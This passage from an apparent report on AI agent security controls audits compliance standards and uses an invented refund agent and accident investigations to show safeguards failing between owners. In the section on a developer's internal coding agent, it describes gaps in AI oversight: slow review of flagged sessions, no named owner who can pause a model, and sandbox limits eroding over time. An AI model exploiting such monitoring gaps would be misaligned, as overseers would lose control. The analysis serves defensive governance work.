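The same kind of reading turns up problems in the retailer's catalogue. C8 requires a test of model changes before use, but doesn't say that a failed test must stop the change. C2 provides for revoking the agent's credentials on request, but doesn't say who may ask or how quickly the platform team must act. The retailer satisfies C4 by naming a person who can stop the agent, even if that person is on holiday.

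### Responsibility, scope and false gaps

Many of the vague controls use the passive voice. Under the tax standard, access policies "must be reviewed" every three years or after a significant change, but the standard doesn't specify who must review them, so a recruiter with no security training could do it. None of the 21 problem passages in the grid standard specifies who must act. The grid expert confirmed that this causes problems and cited Duke Energy, an electricity company that NERC fined $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. NERC identified confusion over the "ownership of tasks" as a key problem there.

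Stevens and colleagues recommend writing each requirement in the active voice and naming the role responsible. To avoid dictating how a company organises itself, they suggest that a standard require each company to write its own plan of who does what. The retailer has done this for its eight controls by giving each section an owner. But the plan assigns nobody to the rule for restarting a stopped agent, because that rule isn't in the catalogue.

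The card standard's safeguards apply only to the part of a company's network that holds card data. A company could pass an audit with no security on the rest of its network, and an attacker could break in there and try to move into the protected part. An auditor who tests the clauses one at a time will not find this gap, because the clauses about the protected part can all be sound. The researchers thought such an attack would be rare but critical and rated the risk as moderate.

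Reading section by section also produces false gaps. The researchers dropped 15 suspected issues in the tax standard, four because they disagreed and 11 because a later section supplied the missing detail. Those 11 were about one in nine of the 96 suspected issues. The retailer's analyst could make the same mistake by reading only the Oversight section and reporting that nothing removes a stopped agent's access to the payment service, although C2 in the Access section does so.

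Other issues appear only when a reader compares two sections. The doctoral thesis *Optimizing Proactive Measures for Security Operations* (Stevens, 2020) includes the raw findings on the tax standard. One section lets employees read work email on their own devices, and others allow tax data to be sent by email, so tax data can end up on a private phone. The standard also requires agencies to notify the tax authority before they put tax data in the cloud, but not before they put it on virtualised systems, which most clouds use. The audit procedure had no separate step for comparing sections, so a reader had to remember the earlier passage to find issues like these.

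Nobody knows how many issues none of the researchers found, because the experts only judged the ones on the list. The grid expert volunteered one that wasn't on it. Smaller power producers have to follow fewer of the controls, and he thought attackers could use public information to identify these facilities and exploit the gaps.

### Baselines or checklists?

NIST told the researchers that nobody had intended compliance programmes as checklists for audits. MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the public register of software vulnerabilities, similarly replied that the tax standard was never meant to be detailed enough to direct secure coding. On this view, a standard sets a minimum, and each organisation is supposed to add what its own risks require. Many of the 148 issues would then come from reading the documents in a way their writers never intended.

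All four experts, however, had first-hand experience of auditors using the standards as line-by-line checklists. Three auditors who visited New York in early 2018 worked through the tax standard this way, after the city's compliance team had spent about four months preparing. The card and grid experts had used their standards as checklists in their own audits. Four people are too few to show how common the practice is, but it is to be expected when a company is penalised heavily for failing a clause and gains nothing from going further.

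The grid standard can even discourage companies from taking extra precautions. According to its expert, a company that takes them may discover new violations, and NERC can fine it for these even if it reports them itself. He had audited some facilities that go beyond the minimum and others that do exactly what the standard requires.

NIST described what authors intend and the experts described what auditors do, so they are partly talking about different things. The standard's text has the same gaps whether an organisation treats it as a baseline or a checklist, but an organisation that treats it as a baseline is supposed to look for them.

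Many organisations meet every clause and are still exposed. For *Above and Beyond* (2022), Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 US security professionals in sectors such as government, healthcare and education. Ten thought that compliance adequately protected their organisation from most threats, 23 disagreed and seven were unsure. Thirty-seven said their organisation had added measures of its own, including seven of the ten who considered compliance adequate. The most common addition was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

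This supports NIST's account of how organisations should behave, but their reasons are less reassuring. Twenty-one of the 40 mentioned, without being asked, that past incidents had led their organisation to add measures. In those cases the search for gaps began after something had gone wrong. Added measures can also interfere with existing controls. For example, end-to-end encryption can prevent the logging that some standards require. Respondents reported 46 added measures that nobody had checked for compatibility with the standards.

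The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers could not always tell whether a measure went beyond the rules. Under one widely used NIST framework, for example, authentication should be proportionate to the risk, so an organisation could regard multi-factor authentication as either required or extra.

### The Target breach

Critics of compliance often cite Target, the US retail chain. Auditors certified it under the card standard in September 2013. In November and December, attackers stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

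The case is weaker evidence about the standard than it first appears. According to Chiacu's report for Reuters, Senate staff found no sign that Target had responded to warnings that someone was installing malicious software on its system. Wiggin and Dana's *Kill chain analysis of Target data breach is a chilling read* notes that the company had substantial security policies and a sophisticated security staff. If the standard required Target to act on such warnings, the company broke a control and the breach reveals no gap, but if it required only a warning system, there was a gap. A certificate from September cannot settle this, because it doesn't show what staff did in November.

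The retailer's C6 has the same weakness. It requires the security team to review alerts within 24 hours, but a team that reads an alert on time and does nothing still complies.

### Inherited flaws and slow repairs

Of the 81 issues in the tax standard, 40 were in a section that the tax authority had copied from older versions of NIST's SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. NIST now plans to adapt this catalogue for AI agents.

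Stevens also reports an audit of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, which builds on a 2013 version of the same catalogue. Three of the original researchers found 46 issues in 325 controls, but no outside experts checked their findings. Thirty-one were ambiguous specifications, and 11 of these gave no time limit or frequency. For example, one company could audit the use of administrator privileges every time and another every 60 days, and both would comply. The most serious finding was that the controls that deal with remote access and encryption keys set no requirements for protecting the keys, even though many FedRAMP controls depend on them. An attacker who obtained the keys could defeat safeguards in several sections at once.

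FedRAMP also still required regular password changes, although NIST had withdrawn that advice in another publication. A flaw in one catalogue can evidently remain in catalogues based on it for years after the original publisher has changed its position. Anyone who uses SP 800-53 to build a list of controls for AI agents will need a way to track later corrections.

Responses to the 2020 audit varied widely. The group drafting version 4 of the card standard told the researchers that it had already extended the safeguards to the whole network and was considering their comments on ambiguous wording. The grid expert promised to raise the findings in future working groups, but expected the next revision to take years. NIST offered to use the findings, and was already trying to remove ambiguity and clarify responsibilities in its draft of the next SP 800-53. The researchers tried to contact the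 tax authority nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. The managers of the public vulnerability registers declined to record the issues because the registers accept flaws in software, not flaws in standards.

FedRAMP has since set more specific deadlines. Nextgov's *Compliance theater is over* (2026) reports that under the new FedRAMP 20x programme, providers must begin to reduce the risk from serious vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within two to four days. This addresses the complaint about a lack of deadlines for one important task, though the audit may not have prompted the change.

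### Audits of AI standards

The closest equivalent for AI is *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), which adapts the 2020 method. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's toolkit on AI and data protection, and the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They found 136 concerns, with an alpha between 0.84 and 0.90. Four industry experts checked the findings. Under-defined processes were again among the main causes.

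The study reports that the NIST framework leaves 69% of identified risks unaddressed, but the researchers identified those risks by looking for faults in the framework, so the figure is not the share of all AI threats that the framework misses. The baseline objection is also stronger here than it was for the tax or card standards, because the UK and EU documents were designed to protect people's rights and promote trustworthy AI. The study accepts that they may do that job well, and criticises organisations that use them as security standards.

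*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes a related argument, that a company can comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Outsiders often can't even establish whether a company complies. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards.

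None of the three documents in the 2025 study is a control standard for agents, and nobody appears to have published a line-by-line audit of AIUC-1. Such an audit would be manageable. The FedRAMP audit took three experienced people three weeks, from first reading to finished paper, and AIUC-1 has only 51 requirements, though each contains more specific controls. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the auditors would have to reread at least the changed requirements and any others that rely on them each time.

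## What goes missing when one safeguard is divided among several owners?

The retailer names an owner for each control, but nobody owns the steps between them. The controls only protect the retailer if they work one after another, so every owner can do their job in full while the agent still pays out $20,000 in wrongful refunds in an hour.

### A safeguard as a loop

To stop the 400 refunds, someone first has to set a rule, for example that more than 20 refunds an hour is suspicious. A person or a program then has to detect that the agent has broken it. Someone with the authority to interrupt the business has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. The safeguard is a loop, because the person who decided also needs to find out whether the decision worked. The agent may still be running under a second set of credentials.

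*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) describes such loops in control engineering terms. A controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out on the controlled process, and a sensor reports the process's state to the controller. At the retailer, the person who can stop the agent is the controller, the stop switch is the actuator, the agent's refunds are the controlled process, and the log with its alerts is the sensor.

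A controller acts on a picture of the process, which may be wrong. In an example from Fleming and Leveson, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered that the spacecraft had already landed and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. If nobody tells the person in operations about the refunds, that person will assume the agent is working normally.

The loop also has to be fast enough:

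time to stop the agent = detection + notification + decision + action

Suppose software raises an alert after 5 minutes, the person in charge takes 10 minutes to decide, and the platform team takes 15 minutes to revoke the agent's credentials. At $20,000 an hour, those 30 minutes cost the retailer $10,000. If the alert also waits 12 hours for someone to pass it on, the loss is $250,000, although nobody was slow at any task the catalogue gave them. To keep the loss below $5,000, the retailer would have to complete the whole process in under 15 minutes. No single team can promise that, so the retailer would need to set an overall time limit and divide it among the teams.

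### How AI catalogues divide the duties

The AI Controls Matrix divides duties among companies as well as teams. Virtualization Review lists five roles in version 1.1, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidance for them. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), for example, is for companies that develop, train and distribute models. If the retailer had bought its refund agent as a finished product, the roles might look like this:

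| Role | Work | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and distributes models | The company whose model the agent uses |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs the platform that connects models to business systems | The company that runs the agent's platform |
| Application provider | Builds the application that people use | The vendor of the refund agent |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the computing infrastructure | The company that rents out the servers |
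| AI customer | Uses AI services and applications | The retailer |

Control SEF-07 requires a "timely and effective response to security incidents" according to their category and severity. The wording is the same for every role, but the guidance differs. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) recommends that the platform company classify incidents in its own systems separately from incidents in the model, estimate the extent of each, and keep the records that investigators will need. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends that the customer map its suppliers' severity levels to its own response levels and coordinate its investigation "when possible". All roles should plan their responses in advance and automate some of them, such as blocking access to an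 application.

In the case of the 400 refunds, the platform company would see valid calls to a payment tool that the agent has permission to use. It might rate them as a minor anomaly or not notice them. The retailer's finance staff would see $20,000 leaving the account, but they may have no access to the platform's records. Either company could block the agent, since the advice on blocking applies to both, but SEF-07 doesn't settle which of them decides. The vendor may hesitate to shut down a customer's refunds without being asked, while the retailer may wait for the vendor to fix its product.

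The staff may not even treat the refunds as a security incident. If an employee loaded the wrong returns policy, nobody attacked anything.

Other controls in the matrix supply some of the missing links. SEF-03 requires an incident response plan that includes a strategy for notifying the relevant internal departments, affected customers and business partners. The retailer's own catalogue has no such requirement, so adopting SEF-03 would improve it. LOG-03 requires a system that sends alerts to "responsible stakeholders", but each organisation has to work out who they are. SEF-06 requires a process for sorting security events by urgency. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance recommends central coordination between all five roles for this, but the control itself does not require it.

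STA-05 comes closest to addressing divided ownership. It requires organisations to "delineate the shared ownership" of all the controls in the matrix, and the guidance recommends a table that maps each control to roles, responsibilities and escalation paths. Such a table has one row per control, so if no control covers the handover from the platform company to the retailer, the table can be complete without giving that handover an owner.

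An audit may miss the handover for a similar reason. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers the vendor's side. Under AIS-11, which requires security boundaries for agents, the auditor verifies that the vendor has defined, documented and approved what each agent may do. One auditor could find everything in order at the vendor, and another at the retailer, without either checking that a warning from one company reaches the other. A joint exercise would be a better test, because a single rehearsal would probably reveal that nobody had the right phone number. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that customers take part in such exercises with their suppliers.

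The Coalition for Secure AI's risk map also assigns each control to named roles. An agent's provider and the application developer are responsible for logging the agent's actions, while those in charge of governance are responsible for detecting threats and raising alerts. Incident response falls to eight roles, from the model provider to the end user, and its description is one short sentence. With so many owners, each can reasonably expect another to act first.

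### How STECA checks a plan

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduced Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding such omissions before anyone builds the system. STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes in ordinary language how people and machines will run a planned system. Many older hazard analysis methods need a detailed design, which does not exist at that stage. Fleming and Leveson cite a defence-sector estimate that engineers make 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety during early concept development. A control catalogue resembles a concept of operations because it describes what people should do and leaves out most of the technical detail.

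The analyst first lists the hazards and turns each into a constraint. In air traffic control, for example, the hazard that two aircraft come too close becomes the constraint that they must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart en route. The analyst then reads the document passage by passage and records who or what each passage is about, whether that person or thing is a controller, an actuator, a controlled process or a sensor, and the reason for that classification. The analyst uses these notes to draw a set of loops and joins them into a control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each process and what information comes back.

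The analyst then makes three checks:

- **Complete loops.** Does every controller have suitable goals, a way to act on the process and feedback about changes in it?
- **Adequate safety duties.** Is at least one controller responsible for preventing each hazard, and do any of the controllers' other goals conflict with that duty?
- **Coordination.** Where several controllers can affect the same process, could they give inconsistent commands or hold different pictures of its state?

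Fleming and Leveson tried this on a US plan for air traffic control in which software would compute a path in space and time for every flight. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so the hazard of two aircraft getting too close had an owner. It also gave controllers the goal of keeping each aircraft on its agreed path, but a command that returns one aircraft to its path could sometimes bring it too close to another. Fleming and Leveson therefore proposed that separation take precedence in all procedures and software, and that the separation alert be more prominent than the path alert when both go off together.

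They also found that an aircraft could receive one approved path from air traffic control and another from its airline's operations centre. Detailed rules could keep the two consistent, but Fleming and Leveson suggested a simpler solution, which was to remove the handover by ending the airline's part in the negotiation once a flight is active.

An earlier safety assessment of the same plan listed "human error" as the cause of a related hazard, which does little to help a designer prevent it. The STECA result is clearly more useful, but the method's inventors made the comparison and chose the examples.

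### Missing owners in AI safety frameworks

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STECA to the safeguards around a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. It also used STPA and another method, FRAM, to study unsafe commands and the gradual erosion of safeguards in everyday work. AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so the researchers wrote one for a generic company. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on system cards and risk reports, and on laws such as California's SB 53, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced models.

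They worked in two passes. In the first, they used only these official documents to model who controls what. They labelled each element as explicitly stated, implied or absent, and did not fill gaps by guessing what a sensible company would do. They made an exception for practices so common that nobody would take their omission from the documents to mean they were absent. From this model they derived requirements that the described arrangements must meet to be coherent. In the second pass, they compared the requirements with outside evidence, such as operational research, investigative reporting and accounts from whistleblowers, and marked each requirement "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown". They turned every "unknown" into a request for a specific disclosure.

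The first pass produced about 50 findings across 21 control relationships, each linking a controller, an action, a process and a feedback channel. The documents were fairly detailed on monitoring and enforcement, and most of the findings in those areas concerned whether a safeguard was fast or large enough. For example, human reviewers look at a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. In that time, the refund agent could issue another 200 refunds.

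The documents had much less on who sets policy and who coordinates. For four actions, they named nobody to carry them out:

- Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access.
- Assess catastrophic risk from the model's internal use and write the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires.
- Pause or restrict the model, or switch to a weaker but trusted one, if confidence in it drops.
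- Report safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

For the first three, the researchers also found no feedback channel. Whoever has the power to pause the model would need evidence that confidence in it had dropped, and the documents do not specify where that evidence would come from.

Four enforcement mechanisms had the opposite problem. The documents described access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code and sandboxes (restricted environments where the agent runs), but did not name anyone who writes the policies they enforce. A sandbox can enforce its policy perfectly and still allow too much. If staff add one reasonable exception a week, reviewers who examine each code change separately may never see how far the limits have moved in a year.

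The researchers also found that a named safety officer could authorise temporary deployment inside the company before a full audit, while nobody had matching authority to narrow a deployment. This overstates the gap, because their own table of control relationships gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The documents do not name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use. That gap is also one of the four actions without an executor, and the access policy likewise appears in two groups of findings, so adding the groups together would count both twice.

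Carlucci and colleagues caution that something missing from public documents may still exist in practice. A company may well have someone who can pause its model but not have said so publicly. If so, adding one sentence to its safety framework would answer the criticism. The omission still matters because outsiders can't verify a duty without knowing who holds it, and it matters most for the duties that SB 53 imposes.

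The generic company is also based on documents from several developers, so no single developer necessarily has all the gaps. Other analysts might draw the loops differently and get 30 findings or 70. The specific omissions are therefore more useful than the total, because anyone can look for a missing name in the documents, and a company can check its own arrangements in an afternoon.

### A responsibility table for the refund agent

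The retailer can apply the same idea to its own catalogue using a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each part of the loop. For each cell, the analyst looks for a control that requires somebody to do that part. If no written control requires it, the entry is "nobody", even if a colleague would probably help.

| Hazard | Sets the rule | Detects the problem | Passes it on | Decides | Acts | Time limit |
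|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues hundreds of small wrongful refunds | Nobody (C3 applies only above $500) | Security logs calls and reviews alerts (C5, C6) | Nobody | Operations has a named person who can stop the agent (C4) | Operations (C4); platform team on request (C2) | 24 hours to review alerts (C6), none for the rest |
| Agent pays twice after a restart | Nobody | Security logs both payments (C5) | Nobody | Nobody decides when a restart is safe | Nobody checks for unfinished payments | None |
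| New model version believes every complaint | Nobody sets a pass mark | Procurement tests the change (C8) | Nobody | Nobody has to reject a failed version | Operations can stop the agent (C4) | Test before use (C8) |

The gaps in the first row are easy to miss. Security receives the alert, if there is one, and operations can stop the agent, but no control requires security to tell operations about the alert. No control requires either team to ask the platform team to revoke the agent's credentials.

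On a weekday afternoon, any competent security analyst who saw 400 odd refunds would probably call someone about them. As with the published AI frameworks, an empty cell does not prove that nobody does the work, so the retailer's analyst should ask the teams before reporting a gap in practice. The empty cell is still a gap in the catalogue, and an unwritten habit may disappear when the one analyst who knew whom to call changes jobs.

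To close the gap, the retailer could require security to call the named person in operations within five minutes of an alert about refund volume, and to call a deputy if nobody answers. Operations would have to keep one of the two on duty at all times, because an unanswered call does not stop any refunds. Someone would also have to set up the alert.

The retailer could avoid the phone call by giving operations the whole loop. But operations would then be monitoring its own agent, and it may be under pressure to settle complaints quickly. Keeping detection in a separate team is a reasonable precaution, though it makes the handover necessary.

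Automation avoids the handover without giving up the separate check. If the payment service refuses any refund beyond the first 20 in an hour, detection, decision and action all happen in software within seconds. People still have to set the limit. Suppose operations raises it to 200 for the January returns and nobody has the job of lowering it again. In June the cap would still work as configured, but it would let the agent pay out $10,000 an hour in wrongful refunds. The retailer therefore needs a named owner for the limit as well as for the software that enforces it, and any temporary increase should have an end date.

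## Which past failures came from hazards that fell between documents?

Official investigations of a lost spacecraft, a fire on a military aircraft and two airliner crashes offer better evidence than the invented refund agent on whether missing handovers do real harm. In each case, several teams held documents about part of the danger, and somebody had done a check before the accident. The theft of customer data from the bank Capital One is another case, though the evidence is thinner.

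Investigators usually find several problems at once, and three are easy to confuse. The catalogue may be missing a safeguard, which is a gap. Staff may fail to carry out a safeguard that is in the catalogue. Or the analysis may rest on a false assumption, for example if the retailer counts on its staff to notice odd refunds because they always did when clerks issued them by hand. A false assumption is not itself a gap, but it is often why nobody thought a safeguard was necessary.

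### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the Mars Polar Lander mission, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the main contractor. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board concluded that the software had probably shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground, causing the lander to hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

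Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them off as soon as one leg signalled contact. But the legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and this movement could briefly set off a sensor. In tests the false signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always count as a landing, one between 10 and 20 milliseconds might count, depending on its timing, and a shorter one never would.

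The software stored the false landing in memory and never cleared it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "landed" position. By then the leg had stopped moving and the sensor correctly read "not landed", so the sensor passed the check. The software also had a stored landing signal and permission to act, so all its conditions for stopping the engines were met. The retailer's double payment has a similar cause, since the restarted agent also acts on an out-of-date record.

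The system requirements contained a sentence that could have prevented this. It prohibited use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. The same requirement also called for sensor readings to start before the lander entered the atmosphere, which kept the load on the processor constant. According to JPL's board, engineers copied every touchdown requirement into the software specification except the sentence about when to start using the data. The programmers tested only what was in the specification, so nobody tested for the missing rule.

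Copying the sentence might not have been enough. It didn't explain the rule or mention false signals, so a programmer could have taken "use" to mean "stop the engines", which the software already waited until 40 metres to do.

Lockheed Martin had several chances to notice the problem. On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs produced the false signal. Two weeks later programmers and engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering that signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs on the actual spacecraft with the software running, but the sensors sent nothing because an error in a drawing had led to faulty wiring. The technicians corrected the wiring and confirmed that the sensors worked by pushing up on the footpads, but they never unfolded the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor that was permanently on. The software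 correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design.

The last check came closest to catching the problem. After JPL lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, it asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. Their fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a failure, included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts accepted that description as evidence that the safeguard worked and had no further concerns.

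Anyone starting from the hazard would have had to ask what could set the landing signal before the landing, and what would clear it. They would have needed the leg test results to answer the first question and the code to answer the second. The board thought the mechanical engineers might not have told the software engineers about the test results in time. It blamed the poor communication between groups partly on the budget, which was about half that of the earlier Mars Pathfinder. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas had only one person.

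An engineer found the fault by accident after the loss. During a test of the next lander, he pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored signal.

The explanation is only probable, because the project had saved money by not transmitting data during the descent, and the board could not rule out other causes. But engineers unfolded the next lander's legs twice at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one false signal lasted long enough to stop the engines. The board had little doubt about the explanation.

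### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on his independent inquiry, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay near the fuel tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct (executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*). *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the crew could not reach the fire and that the area had no automatic fire suppression.

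The hazard built up over 20 years. The manufacturer fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969, its successor added another section in about 1979, and a permanent refuelling system followed in about 1989. An engineer who examined only the fuel system or only the hot-air system could easily have missed the danger, because it came from having both in the same bay. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* describes a method for finding such hazards and warns that a low-risk system can create new ones when installed next to another system. According to AAPWG, a UK working group on ageing aircraft, many military aircraft entered service before this method became established, and later modifications may have invalidated the analyses done on others.

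From 2001 to 2005 three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case, a set of documents meant to identify, assess and reduce the hazards that could destroy the aircraft. BAE Systems, the contractor, was responsible for the first two phases, and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team for the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. The project team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and it later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave found that all three organisations had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed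 the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

Someone needed to ask whether fuel could reach the hot duct in the bay by any route, including the refuelling system, and what would put out the fire if it did. Someone also needed to count the hazards that were still open, which required no special expertise. If a rule had barred anyone from signing off a safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard was unassessed, and someone outside the project had enforced it, H73 would at least have gone back to the engineers.

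Haddon-Cave's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident is a counterfactual judgement. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and investigators had to rely on photographs and recovered recording equipment, but two leading agencies, one British and one American, confirmed the main conclusions about the cause of the fire. Air Commodore George Baber, who headed the project team, also conceded much of the case against it. Army Technology reported that he told the inquest there had been mistakes in the hazard assessment and called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe.

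### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it points too steeply into the oncoming air. In its later review of the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021) listed two problems with MCAS first among the safety issues: it relied on a single sensor for the angle of the air, and it could reset and repeat its commands.

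The hazard was that a faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots were still working out what was wrong.

Before the FAA allowed airlines to fly the 737 MAX, Boeing carried out a functional hazard assessment, which considers what happens when each function fails, and a system safety assessment. The FAA delegated many of its own approvals to a unit of Boeing employees, and a separate FAA board judged what training pilots would need. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine this process. The team published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

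Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and then extended it to low speeds, which made a relatively benign system much more aggressive. The reviewers found that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard and safety assessments to reflect the change. Nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents that went to the FAA. Those documents were so extensive and fragmented that the reviewers struggled to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

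The FAA also has a rule for new versions of an existing aircraft, under which the manufacturer reassesses only what has changed and what the change affects. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes. But it didn't require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the aircraft. An auditor checking compliance with the rule would have found nothing wrong.

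The hazard assessment also relied on four assumptions about pilots, including one from the FAA's own guidance that a pilot who felt strong forces on the controls would act immediately to reduce them. The crews in the accidents did not. During certification, someone also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the board responsible for training did not fully know about the system and could not judge what pilots needed to learn. The deletion may have seemed harmless because, in theory, a pilot can correct the controls without knowing which software moved them. But Boeing's analysis now depended on pilots reacting quickly to a failure they had never heard of, and the training board could not see this.

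A hazard-driven check of the 737 MAX would have had to cover the case where the sensor is wrong, MCAS keeps acting and the crew takes longer to respond than Boeing expects. It would also have needed repeating each time the design changed. The retailer could have the same problem on a smaller scale if it set its $500 approval limit when clerks issued ten refunds a day, then kept the limit when it brought in an agent that can issue 400 an hour. C3 would have the same wording but protect the retailer much less.

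The review is better evidence about the documents than about the crashes. The team had about five months, and its task was to examine certification, not to determine why the aircraft crashed. The reviewers also phrased some points as questions, such as whether poor communication contributed to the failure to see what a more aggressive MCAS could do.

### Capital One

In 2019 a former employee of Amazon's cloud business stole data on about 100 million American and 6 million Canadian customers of Capital One, which kept the data in Amazon's cloud. Poston (2019), in *Lessons learned*, attributes the theft to a misconfigured firewall that had permission to read every stored file. ISACA's *What We Should Learn From the Capital One Data Breach*, which draws on court documents, reports that the attacker sent commands through the firewall to a server and obtained credentials that gave access to the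 stored files.

According to the software vendor Doppler (2025), Amazon had to protect the physical infrastructure and core services, while Capital One was responsible for its firewalls, applications and access rights. Doppler therefore places the root cause of the breach on Capital One's side. It also argues that fixing the technical flaw does not reveal larger problems in the chain of command, and illustrates that chain with a diagram from *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (Khan, Kabanov and colleagues, 2023).

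The steps of the attack fit all three kinds of failure. If Capital One had a rule like the retailer's C1, which allows only minimum permissions, its staff broke the rule. If the rule covered employees' accounts but no rule covered firewalls, the catalogue had a gap. If engineers gave the firewall wide access because they believed no outsider could send commands through it, they made a false assumption. The Target breach leaves a similar doubt. The Capital One breach is therefore better evidence of the harm one excessive permission can do than of a hazard that fell between two companies' documents.

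In a hazard-driven check, Capital One would have started with the customer files, listed the people and programs that could read them, and asked what would happen if an attacker took control of each one. The list would have included the firewall, which most people think of as a safeguard rather than a way in.

### Which of these were gaps?

| Case | Safeguard missing | Safeguard listed but not carried out | False assumption |
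|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | The software specification had no rule against using early sensor data | The system requirements had the rule, but engineers did not pass it on | Tests with a permanently stuck sensor showed that the software could handle false signals |
| Nimrod | No clear example | Three organisations had to assess the hazards or check the work, and left H73 unresolved | Thirty years of flying showed that the aircraft was safe |
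| 737 MAX | The rule for changed aircraft did not require an analysis of all interactions | Boeing did not consistently update its assessments | Pilots would react immediately |
| Capital One | Unclear | Probably the correct configuration of the firewall | Unclear |

The Mars Polar Lander appears in both of the first two columns because its classification depends on which document serves as the catalogue. The system requirements contained a rule that was missing from the software specification, so the failure was a gap in the specification but a failure by the engineers to carry out an existing rule in the requirements. Many organisations similarly have a company-wide catalogue and separate procedures for each team. If the retailer's catalogue limited refunds to 20 an hour but the instructions for setting up the payment service omitted the limit, a review of only the catalogue would find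 nothing missing. A reviewer therefore has to trace each safeguard down to the document that people work from.

Boeing's outdated assessments are also hard to classify. If the certification process required an update after every design change, Boeing neglected a safeguard. But the reviewers recommended that the FAA consider adding "feedback paths" to the process, which suggests that the process didn't ensure such updates and so had a gap.

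These kinds of failure need different remedies. Adding a rule about early sensor data to the software specification might have saved the Mars Polar Lander. Adding another entry to the Nimrod's list of hazards would probably have achieved little, because the organisations responsible had not dealt with the entries already on it. When a failure comes from a false assumption, the remedy is to test the assumption, for example by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a faulty sensor and no warning.

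### What accidents cannot show

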